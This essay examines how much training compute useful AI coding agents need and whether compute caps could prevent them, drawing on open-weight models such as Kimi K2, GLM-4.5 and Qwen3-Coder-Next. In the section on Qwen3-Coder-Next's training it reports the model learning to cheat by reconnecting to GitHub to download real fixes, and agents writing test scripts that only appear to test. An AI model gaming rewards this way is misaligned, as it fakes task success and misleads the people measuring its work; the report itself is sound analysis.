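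Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, claims a higher share for 2026. It reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base. The blog post also claims that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at the leading companies, but Composer is its clearest case, and one coding product is weak evidence for the whole industry.

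### What happens when the share grows

Suppose pretraining takes P FLOP and reinforcement learning takes a fraction s of that. Then

total = P × (1 + s).

While s is small, a developer can scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute. Increasing s tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, adds 9% to the total, well within the error of any outside estimate. The next tenfold increase, to s = 1, adds 82%, and another, to s = 10, makes the total 5.5 times as large.

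Under a cap of C FLOP, a developer whose post-training uses s times as much compute as pretraining can use at most C / (1 + s) to pretrain the base model. That is 99% of the cap at s = 0.01, half at s = 1 and an eleventh at s = 10. At the higher ratios, agentic training leaves much less compute for pretraining. A cap that would have done little to prevent the jump from GPT-4o to o1 would therefore be a much more serious obstacle to a developer trying to repeat xAI's approach.

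Epoch expected this squeeze to come soon even without a cap. Reinforcement learning compute had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, but once it makes up a large part of total training compute, it can only grow as fast as the total, which was growing about fourfold a year. Its growth might slow earlier if developers run out of suitable problems for models to practise on.

It is harder to estimate how much a developer would lose. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's benchmark charts to compare more reinforcement learning with longer reasoning at the time of use (inference). He found that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If he is right, the big gains of 2025 came from a very low starting point, and a cap that stopped further scaling would deprive developers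 of only modest improvements.

Inference doesn't count towards the cap, so developers would have good reason to use more of it to improve their models instead. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The cost of the inference needed for a given skill also falls quickly, so getting around a cap this way becomes easier over time.

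### Does post-training create the agent?

OpenAI's models are the strongest evidence that more post-training can greatly improve a model without a new pretraining run. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI reused the same base model, a single pretraining run supported a rise from 30.7% to 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified in 15 months, and from 9 to 137 minutes in METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o in science and mathematics to a new training method, without much more training compute. If OpenAI did reuse the base, a regulator who watched only for new pretraining runs would have noticed GPT-4.5 but missed o1, o3 and GPT-5.

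Grok 4 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 147.4 for Grok 4, 146.8 for o3 and 150.0 for GPT-5 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. xAI used a far larger base model than OpenAI and plenty of reinforcement learning, but Grok 4 came out about level with o3. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". So the amount of post-training compute doesn't determine capability by itself either. The quality of the methods and practice tasks also seems to matter a lot, and a compute cap can't limit that.

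The opposing view is that post-training only brings out abilities a strong base model already has. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model has to succeed sometimes for it to work. If the developer gives the model 64 attempts at each practice problem, a base that solves such problems once in a thousand attempts will succeed at least once on about one problem in 16. A base that solves them once in a million attempts will succeed on only about one problem in 16,000, and nearly all of the compute will be wasted. A better base can therefore determine whether the training works at all.

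This argument is sound for a single hard problem but weaker for whole agents. Developers can start with easy problems and work up, or fine-tune the model on examples first. A base model that can do each short step of a long task may also still lack the habit of checking its work or trying a second approach. GPT-4, for instance, recovered poorly from failed edits. Whether training that adds such habits "creates" an agent or "brings it out" is partly a matter of wording. For a cap, the important threshold is the smallest base model that an affordable amount of post-training can turn into a useful agent.

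### Borrowed bases and Claude Opus 4

A model built on another developer's open base is a cleaner test of what post-training adds, because the new developer didn't choose what went into pretraining. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra started from Llama 3.1-405B and was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It reached reasoning scores comparable to R1's and o1's with less than 1% as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. That is surprisingly little if post-training accounts for all of the model's ability, but R1's solutions shouldn't have been needed if post-training only brings out what the base contains. The most likely explanation is that the base supplied general competence and R1 supplied a way of using it. These scores are mostly for mathematics, science and programming questions, so they are weak evidence about long tasks with tools.

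Composer 1.5 is a coding agent. Cursor may not have pretrained its base model, but it kept that base fixed while scaling up reinforcement learning, so any improvement between versions came from post-training. If Cursor used more compute for this than was used to pretrain the base, post-training probably did much more than bring out abilities the base already had. The case is a problem both for people who hope a cap won't affect post-training and for people who think a cap on new pretraining runs would be enough. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models would forbid a repeat of Composer 1.5 on any base pretrained with more compute than that.

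Claude Opus 4 can be compared with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside it in May 2025 and presumably gave much the same post-training. Epoch estimates training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Sonnet 4. Both estimates are speculative. Epoch's notes give a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Opus 4, based mainly on the belief that the model is a scaled-up relative of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

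Anthropic reported 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4. METR estimated their time horizons at 80 and 65 minutes. So roughly three times the compute made no difference to short repairs and may have helped a little with longer tasks, although the gap in horizons is well within METR's margin of error. A bigger base therefore seems to add little to this kind of work above some size. The comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of smaller bases, because Sonnet 4's was probably at least as large as GPT-4's.

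The evidence favours post-training as the main source of agentic progress from late 2024 to mid-2025, on top of bases that were already strong. None of the full-sized models in the table shows what heavy agentic training does for a base trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The closest example is o3-mini, which did very well on one coding benchmark and badly on another.

### The missing figures for 2026

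These comparisons stop in 2025 because the available compute estimates stop there. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its Capabilities Index in September 2026, but no outsider appears to have published a training compute figure for either model, or for any other closed frontier model from 2026. Epoch's summary of its main findings that month still listed the training run for Grok 4, then more than a year old, as the largest known.

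That probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in scaling. In 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Even if he was right, a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning would exceed 10^27 FLOP in total. The most capable agents of 2026 could have used more or less than 10^27 FLOP.

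## Open-weight agents of 2025 trained on 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually publish the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic keep these numbers secret for their best models. Six times the product of the two gives the pretraining compute, so it doesn't have to be estimated from costs or benchmark scores. Several open models released between December 2024 and August 2025 were also good at coding, which makes them the strongest evidence on how little compute a useful agent needs.

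DeepSeek gives the figures for its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3's base, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, give the figures for their models in *Kimi K2* (2025) and *GLM-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is less complete. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B come second-hand from DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*.

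| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | SWE-bench Verified | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 42.0% | Agentless |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 37 billion | V3's base | about 3.4 × 10^24 | 49.2% | probably Agentless |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 65.4% | OpenHands |
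| Qwen3-Coder-480B | July 2025 | 35 billion | 7.5 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 67% | OpenHands |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 64.2% | OpenHands |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5.1 billion | "trillions" | 2 to 5 × 10^24, possibly less | 62.4% | Terminal tool |

All six are mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 3% of them for each token. Its score in the table is the one Alibaba and Zhipu both report, but Moonshot's own figure is 65.8%.

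Agentless takes the model through fixed steps of finding the faulty code, writing a patch and checking it, so the model never chooses its next action. The two DeepSeek scores therefore measure the ability to repair code more than the ability to work independently.

The score for gpt-oss-120b is for its highest reasoning setting. It solved 52.6% at the medium setting and 47.9% at the low setting, so using more inference compute is enough to raise its score above 50%. OpenAI also leaves out 23 of the 500 problems. If the model had failed all of those, its best score would still be about 60%.

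### How firm the compute figures are

DeepSeek also published its chip-hours, which provide a second check on DeepSeek-V3's figure. Pretraining took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated from parameters and tokens is 34% of that, an ordinary utilisation for a large run.

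R1 added 147,000 chip-hours, including work on an experimental predecessor. Even if the chips had run at full 16-bit speed, that would be only 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the 6 × 10^23 that Epoch AI estimated for R1's reinforcement learning. At the 5% to 20% utilisation that Epoch assumes for this kind of training, it comes to between 3 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining rather than the 20% implied by Epoch's estimate. Using 8-bit arithmetic could at most double that. R1's total is therefore probably a little below the 4 × 10^24 that MIRI gives. If R1 is a fair guide to o1, OpenAI's reinforcement learning also started from a lower level than Epoch thought.

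The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is the least certain. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours, which at 30% to 50% utilisation is 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI puts the model at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require either 66% utilisation or 8-bit arithmetic. But the model has so few active parameters that pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as V3 or Kimi K2 had, would take only 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Either OpenAI used far more text, or reinforcement learning took a large share of the hours, or the chips were idle much of the time. In the last case, gpt-oss-120b could be under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

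The figure of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-Coder may be too low. *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* describes it as one of three new models based on an earlier and smaller Qwen3 model. If Alibaba reused trained weights or used the older model to generate training text, the figure leaves out some compute.

### The first open model to solve half

R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified in January 2025, four problems short of half. Anthropic reported 49.0% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by the same generous reading R1 reached the level three months after Claude, with about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch estimates for Claude.

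R1 was hardly an agent, though. DeepSeek acknowledges that it could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. Zhipu reports that the updated R1 of May 2025 solved only 41.4% of tasks with OpenHands, where a model has to choose its own actions.

Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was the first model in the table to score above 50% as a real agent, nine months after OpenHands reached 53.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used about a twelfth of Epoch's central estimate of Claude's training compute. On that estimate, the compute needed fell far faster than the threefold a year reported in the research that MIRI cites. Claude's compute could be anywhere from 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reduction could be as small as 3-fold or as large as 17-fold. For Qwen3-Coder, released less than two weeks after Kimi K2, the reduction is about 23-fold on the central estimate.

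Training costs suggest a smaller gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at 5.6 million dollars, assuming a rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. Amodei's remarks suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 20 to 50 million dollars, about 4 to 9 times as much. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which Amodei's may include.

A comparison between two open models avoids the uncertainty about Claude altogether. DeepSeek ran Llama 3.1-405B on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold as V3, and it solved 24.5% against V3's 42.0%. Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as V3. Both developers published their parameters and tokens, so there is little doubt that a model can beat another at repairing code with a small fraction of its compute. (DeepSeek ran the test, but in the same table Claude beat V3 by almost nine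 points, so DeepSeek wasn't only picking flattering results.)

### How the developers taught agentic skill

R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 took similar amounts of compute to train, but Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 are much better agents, most likely because of how they were trained. DeepSeek explains that it used few software tasks in R1's reinforcement learning because they take a long time to check, which slows training. As a result, R1 didn't improve much over V3 on software benchmarks.

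Zhipu built agent work into almost every stage of GLM-4.5's training. After ordinary pretraining, it added whole code repositories, issues with the changes that resolved them, and many synthetic recordings of agents at work. It also raised the length of the training texts from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, which an agent needs to keep track of a long job.

For fine-tuning, Zhipu collected real tools and had language models simulate others. Language models then invented tasks for these tools and attempted them, and several other models judged the attempts. Zhipu kept only the successful attempts.

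The reinforcement learning used GitHub issues and pull requests with executable tests. An attempt ended as soon as the model made a badly formed tool call, and it received no reward. When progress slowed, Zhipu fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on the improved model's answers, then trained that version with reinforcement learning on harder tasks. According to *GLM-4.5*, training on web search and software repair also improved the model on other tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench.

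Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in a similar way. It generated tools, agents, tasks and demonstrations, some in simulation and some in real software environments, then trained the model on tasks with checkable results and on its own critiques of its answers. A later version, from September 2025, scored 69.2%, according to *Kimi-Dev* (2025). Kimi-Dev itself, a 72-billion-parameter model, scored 48.6% after its developers fine-tuned it on public recordings of SWE-agent at work.

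Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 suggest that heavy agentic training can make a useful agent from a base model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. But it is unclear whether stronger models had to exist first. Zhipu says it used "existing" language models to produce demonstrations for GLM-4.5, but doesn't say which ones. If they included closed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a cap that had been in force for years would have prevented those models from being trained, and the same training method might have worked less well.

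### Results on less familiar tasks

The main reason to doubt these scores is that the developers trained the models on GitHub issues, the same kind of material as SWE-bench Verified, so the models could do much worse on unfamiliar work. This concern applies to closed models too, but a young company trying to build a reputation has a particularly strong incentive to train for a well-known benchmark.

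Zhipu's own tests give the doubt some support. The company wrote 52 new programming tasks and had human experts work through them with each model inside Claude Code. GLM-4.5 did better than Qwen3-Coder on 42 tasks and worse on 6, although Qwen3-Coder has the higher score on Verified. Against Claude Sonnet 4, GLM-4.5 won 21, lost 26 and tied 5. Zhipu chose the tasks itself, and the tests didn't measure autonomous work because the experts adjusted their instructions as they went. Still, a gap as large as the one between GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, whose public scores are nearly equal, means that those scores don't fully measure how well the models perform.

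In Zhipu's table, Kimi K2 scored five points below Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, but 10.5 points below it on Terminal-Bench (25.0% against 35.5%). On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has issues in other programming languages, Moonshot reports 47.3% for Kimi K2 and 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both scores are about 20 points lower than the models' developers reported on Verified, so Kimi K2 wasn't unusually dependent on the Python problems.

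OpenAI tested gpt-oss by asking the models to reproduce changes that its employees had made to its private software. The models scored two points below o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small closed reasoning models. Because no outsider had seen the code, this is good evidence against simple memorisation, but the test compares gpt-oss only with another small OpenAI model.

Most of these tests come from companies with a model to promote, so METR's results deserve more weight than such a small number of results usually would. METR judged DeepSeek's mid-2025 models to be about as capable of autonomous work as the best closed models of late 2024. Two of those closed models, o1-preview and o1, had time horizons of 22 and 39 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the time horizons of DeepSeek's models were probably under an hour.

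Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version that Moonshot released in November 2025, is a less clear case. Moonshot reports 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4, but METR put its time horizon at a little under an hour, against 80 minutes for Opus 4. Such measurements have wide error ranges, but if these estimates are right, the open model was worse at long tasks than its SWE-bench score implied, and it came close to the one-hour level about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Despite that delay, a compute cap that permitted this model would still have permitted a useful agent.

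### Useful at coding, not yet dangerous at hacking

OpenAI also tested what a criminal could do with gpt-oss-120b. Since anyone can retrain an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible at biology and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. Its internal safety group concluded that neither version reached "High", the level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. In simulated networks, where an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack, none of the models tested, including OpenAI's stronger o3, completed any scenario, even with hints.

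In August 2025 a model could solve more than half of SWE-bench Verified and still fail to break into a simple network by itself. This favours basing a compute cap on dangerous skills rather than useful ones, because the cap could then be set above the compute that useful agents need. But OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, and it says such results are probably lower bounds, since better scaffolds could bring out more capability. The weights have been public since then, so anyone can keep trying to get better results from the model.

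### How far below 10^25 these models are

By published counts, all six models are below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GLM-4.5 comes closest, at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and would reach the threshold only if its post-training used more compute than its pretraining. For gpt-oss-120b, 2.1 million chip-hours would total only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP even if the chips ran at 100% of their 16-bit speed, which is impossible in practice.

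Synthetic data could narrow the gap, since the compute used to generate private data also counts towards the European threshold. Moonshot doesn't say how much compute it used to generate Kimi K2's synthetic data. But if a model of Kimi K2's size generated all of it, raising the total to 10^25 FLOP would take more than 100 trillion tokens, about seven times the amount of text in Kimi K2's pretraining.

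Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini probably showed useful coding skill with less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but this relies on outsiders' guesses about their size. For the open-weight models of July 2025, training compute can be calculated from published parameter and token counts. Most of these models exceed MIRI's cap, though Qwen3-Coder used only 1.6 times the cap.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was probably trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Training took roughly a tenth of the chip-hours used for gpt-oss-120b, which is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at full 16-bit speed and less than half of that at normal utilisation. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a larger model to train gpt-oss-20b. At the highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified, less than two percentage points behind gpt-oss-120b.

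## Small coding agents of 2026 trained near or below 10^24 FLOP

One model like gpt-oss-20b could be a fluke, and OpenAI never published how many tokens it was trained on. In 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released several more small open-weight agents. Two of them use only about 3 billion parameters per token, and both have higher reported scores than gpt-oss-20b.

The scores in the table are Alibaba's own. The compute estimates come from the usual formula, six times active parameters times tokens.

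| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | early 2026 | 3 to 3.9 billion | 15 trillion, then "trillions" more | 3 to 7 × 10^23 | 70.6% to 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 3 billion | undisclosed, 15 to 36 trillion assumed | 2.7 to 6.5 × 10^23 | 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified |
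| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 27 billion | undisclosed, 15 to 36 trillion assumed | 2.4 to 5.8 × 10^24 | 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 63.9% on OSWorld-Verified |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | undisclosed, 15 to 36 trillion assumed | 2.4 to 5.8 × 10^24 | 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified |

### How firm the estimates are

Qwen3-Coder-Next has the best-supported figure. Alibaba built it on a general model called Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* (2025) reports that pretraining used 15 trillion tokens, a uniform sample of the 36 trillion that Alibaba had collected for its earlier Qwen3 models. The sum is

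6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The "3 billion" may be rounded down. Nvidia's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking* lists 3.9 billion active parameters, which would raise the result to 3.5 × 10^23.

Alibaba also says that pretraining Qwen3-Next took 9.3% as much compute as pretraining Qwen3-32B, a dense model, which uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for each token. If Qwen3-32B was trained on all 36 trillion tokens, it took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. 9.3% of that is 6.4 × 10^23, which is more than twice the formula's result but still well under 10^24. The true number of FLOP is probably lower, because Alibaba seems to be comparing chip time, and very sparse models tend to use chips less efficiently.

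Next came mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the developer continues training the model on data closer to its intended use. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says only that this stage used trillions of tokens. Each trillion takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP at 3 billion active parameters, so two to ten trillion would add between 3.6 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

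The formula could undercount mid-training compute because it omits the computation that grows with text length. Mid-training used texts of up to 262,144 tokens. Three quarters of the model's layers avoid this growth, but for a text of the maximum length, the omitted computation could still exceed what the formula counts. The total might approach 10^24 FLOP if most of the mid-training text was close to that length, but most code files and web pages are far shorter, so 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP is more plausible.

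Alibaba hasn't published token counts for the other three models, so the table uses a range from Qwen3-Next's 15 trillion tokens to the full 36 trillion of Qwen3. A newer model may well have been trained on more. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is possible but would be a large increase.

The two 27-billion-parameter models are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. They can run on a good desktop machine, but training them takes nine times as much compute per token as training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Training a dense model of this size reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 6 trillion tokens, so both almost certainly exceeded that amount of compute. They would need 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

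Alibaba advertises Qwen3.6-27B as better at coding than its own Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 15 times as many parameters. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) reports that the smaller model scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the larger one 76.2%. But the larger model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so if Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, Qwen3.6-27B took about 1.6 times as much compute. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's result is more remarkable for a compute cap, because it came within four points of Qwen3.6-27B with perhaps a ninth of the compute.

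### How Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next to act

Cao and colleagues explain most of the training process for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but Alibaba hasn't described the training of the Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models in as much detail. The Qwen3-Coder-Next process depends on a huge number of programming tasks whose solutions a computer can check automatically.

The team made these tasks in two ways. It collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub and split each into the faulty code, the fix and the tests. An AI agent then built an isolated environment for running the project and wrote a test script, which had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. Some agents wrote scripts that only appeared to test something, so the team added automatic detection and another agent to remove bad tasks. This left 807,693 tasks from about 53,000 projects.

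The other way was to insert bugs, using either language models or fixed rules, into projects that already had working environments. The team kept a bug only if the project's tests caught it and undoing the change fixed it. A model then described each problem in plain language. This produced another 851,898 tasks, roughly 170 per project.

Mid-training used mostly natural text, including about 600 billion tokens of code arranged by repository rather than by file. The team also added recordings of Qwen3-Coder-480B, the much larger coding model Alibaba released in July 2025, attempting tasks with six scaffolds. They filtered out attempts that failed, never finished or contained malformed commands.

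After fine-tuning on examples, the team trained four specialists from the same starting point, for web development, user experience, single-answer programming questions and software engineering. The software engineering specialist learned by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, with a reward that depended on whether it had finished the task at the end. Exceeding the step limit reduced the reward, and malformed commands brought a separate penalty. During this training, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 steps, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rose as well. Finally, the team trained one model on what the four specialists had learned.

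The specialist also learned to cheat in training. Cao and colleagues had removed the links to the original project and its later history, where the real fix could be found, but as the model became more capable, it started to reconnect to GitHub and download the answer. Cutting off the internet would have stopped legitimate work such as installing packages, so the team blocked any command that combined a repository address with a download tool. After reading attempts by hand, they concluded that the cheating had practically disappeared. For the benchmark runs, however, they mention only removing links, branches and tags, which the agent had learned to get around in training. If the download block wasn't also active, some of the fixes counted in the 71% could have been copied.

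They don't report how much compute the reinforcement learning took, but a generous guess is possible. Suppose the model attempted all 1.66 million tasks eight times, at 100,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token costs 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it costs 6, so the total would be

(1.66 × 10^6) × 8 × 10^5 × 8 × (3 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

about 12% of pretraining. The number of attempts and their length are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to push the model near 10^24 FLOP.

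Much of the effort went into work that adds little to the training FLOP count. Building about 800,000 environments and running projects' tests both take ordinary processors and a lot of cloud software. A government trying to slow this kind of training might learn more from the scale of such environments than from the amount of compute, although many companies run large numbers of software tests for reasons unrelated to training AI.

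### What the teacher contributed

Besides recording demonstrations with Qwen3-Coder-480B, the team used it to rewrite web pages into clean text and write question-and-answer pairs for mid-training. The 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP may therefore be only the compute needed to pass on a skill a larger model already has. It doesn't show that anyone could have produced a useful coding agent from scratch with so little compute.

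There is some direct evidence that the teacher mattered. Cao and colleagues compared mid-training on the original web pages and on the rewritten ones. The rewritten pages raised the score from 54.4% to 63.1% on EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems, and from 36.0% to 48.4% on a version with many programming languages. On a test of predicting what code does, the gain was less than two points. The first two gains are large for rewriting that mostly cleans up existing text, though none of the three tests measures how well a model works as an agent. The team doesn't report an experiment without the teacher's recordings.

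How much the teacher adds to the count depends on whether one includes its own training or only its rewriting of pages. Training the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It has 35 billion active parameters, so writing a token takes 7 × 10^10 FLOP, about four times what the small model uses to learn from that token. Reading the original page takes as much again. If the teacher rewrote a trillion tokens, which is a guess, the reading and writing together would add 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

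| What the count includes | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next's own training | 3 to 7 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus the teacher's rewriting of a trillion tokens | 4 to 8 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 2.0 to 2.4 × 10^24 |

Counting the teacher therefore raises the model's total compute from below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP to at least twice that limit. The total would still be far below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

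Even the last row is probably incomplete. For one part of fine-tuning, the team chose among answers written by its "strongest in-house models", which it did not name. Qwen3-Coder-480B may also have been trained on other models' output. The GitHub data run to September 2025, when many programmers were already using Claude and similar tools, so closed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP probably wrote some of the "natural" code. No accounting rule could trace that contribution, and it is hard to say how much it helped.

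On the other hand, the small model is better than its teacher at several things. With the OpenHands scaffold, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified, against 67% for Qwen3-Coder-480B in Alibaba's earlier report. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, it scored 58.9% against 44.9%. Copying alone is unlikely to produce that. The reinforcement learning, in which the tests rather than the teacher decided what was right, presumably accounts for much of the difference, and a better base model may account for some. (On tests of web development and database queries, the teacher was still slightly ahead.)

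A weaker teacher might therefore have been enough. A model that solves a third of the practice tasks still provides hundreds of thousands of successful recordings for reinforcement learning to build on. Running Alibaba's whole process with no help from any model above 10^24 FLOP would settle this, but it would be expensive, and a company that has a better teacher gains nothing from doing it.

### Which count to use for a cap

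A cap limits each training run separately, so the sum of all the runs in a chain is not always the right number. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP had been in force since before 2025. Alibaba could have trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, but not Qwen3-Coder-480B, which took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have had to use a teacher below the cap, and might have produced a worse agent or taken longer. In that case, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be too low an estimate of the compute at which such an agent could appear.

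A cap that begins now can't take Qwen3-Coder-480B out of circulation, because its weights have been public since July 2025 and nobody can recall every copy. A developer can use it as a teacher with only the compute needed to run it. The relevant figure is then the 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next itself, which may be more than a developer would need today, because later open models are stronger teachers than those Alibaba used. A rule could still count the teacher's training compute, which would put a repeat of Qwen3-Coder-Next over a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but enforcers would have to find out where the training text came from.

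If a cap is meant to prevent something an available model can already do, the relevant figure is the compute needed to train a student to copy that model. If the cap is meant to prevent a skill that no model has, there is no teacher to copy, so the compute used to train students is little guide to how much the first model with that skill would need. Qwen3-Coder-Next therefore doesn't prove that superintelligence could be trained below 10^24 FLOP. It is still relevant to whether a cap could prevent a flood of cheap coding agents, even if it learned by copying.

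The same problem applies to the other three models, but Alibaba's announcements don't name any teachers for them. Qwen3.8-27B came out in the same month as a larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, and probably learned something from it. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the training compute of Qwen3.8-Max, so a count that included it could be many times the figure in the table.

### How much the reported scores can bear

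Alibaba tested all four models itself, under varying conditions. Cao and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-Next with three public scaffolds, and it scored 70.6%, 71.1% and 71.3%. To make the model perform consistently, they trained it with several scaffolds and 21 formats for issuing commands, because they had found that recordings made with one scaffold helped it much less with another.

The Qwen3.6 scores are harder to compare. Alibaba Cloud measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 73.4% on SWE-bench with an internal scaffold, and the same table lists Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 26B-A4B at 17.4%. The gap is much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 51.5% against 34.2%, where Alibaba used a public scaffold. Gemma's poor SWE-bench result may therefore be partly due to a mismatch with Alibaba's internal scaffold. Google may also have trained Gemma less for this kind of work. Either way, a model with 3 or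 4 billion active parameters still needs the right training to be a good agent.

Few evaluations of Qwen3.6-27B come from outside Alibaba. An independent researcher, mrguo6221, posted one on Qwen's Hugging Face page, reporting a score of 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent. This is about nine points below Alibaba's figure, a normal difference between scaffolds, and still well above half.

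The same post claims 90.0% for the unmodified model with Anthropic's Claude Code and a large program that translates between the two. This number needs more caution because OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems, so a system that solves 450 must have passed at least 32 of those. Some of the faulty problems may be solvable after all, or the model may remember the published fixes. The researcher got 87.4% with a different command-line tool and takes this as evidence against cheating, but changing the tool can't rule out memorization. The translation program is also closed, although the patches are public. Until someone repeats the run, the result is best treated as a hint that a good scaffold can still add a lot to a small model.

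Harder tests show more distance from the leading models:

- On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 38.7% and 42.7% with two scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.2% and 51.6%.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 25.8% and 36.2%, and Opus 4.5 between 51.7% and 58.4%.
- On DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B scored only 13.3%, despite its 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

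The Qwen team ran all of these tests and has little reason to make its own models look bad, so the low scores are fairly credible. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen3-Coder-Next falls short on large and complex software projects and sometimes needs more steps than stronger models.

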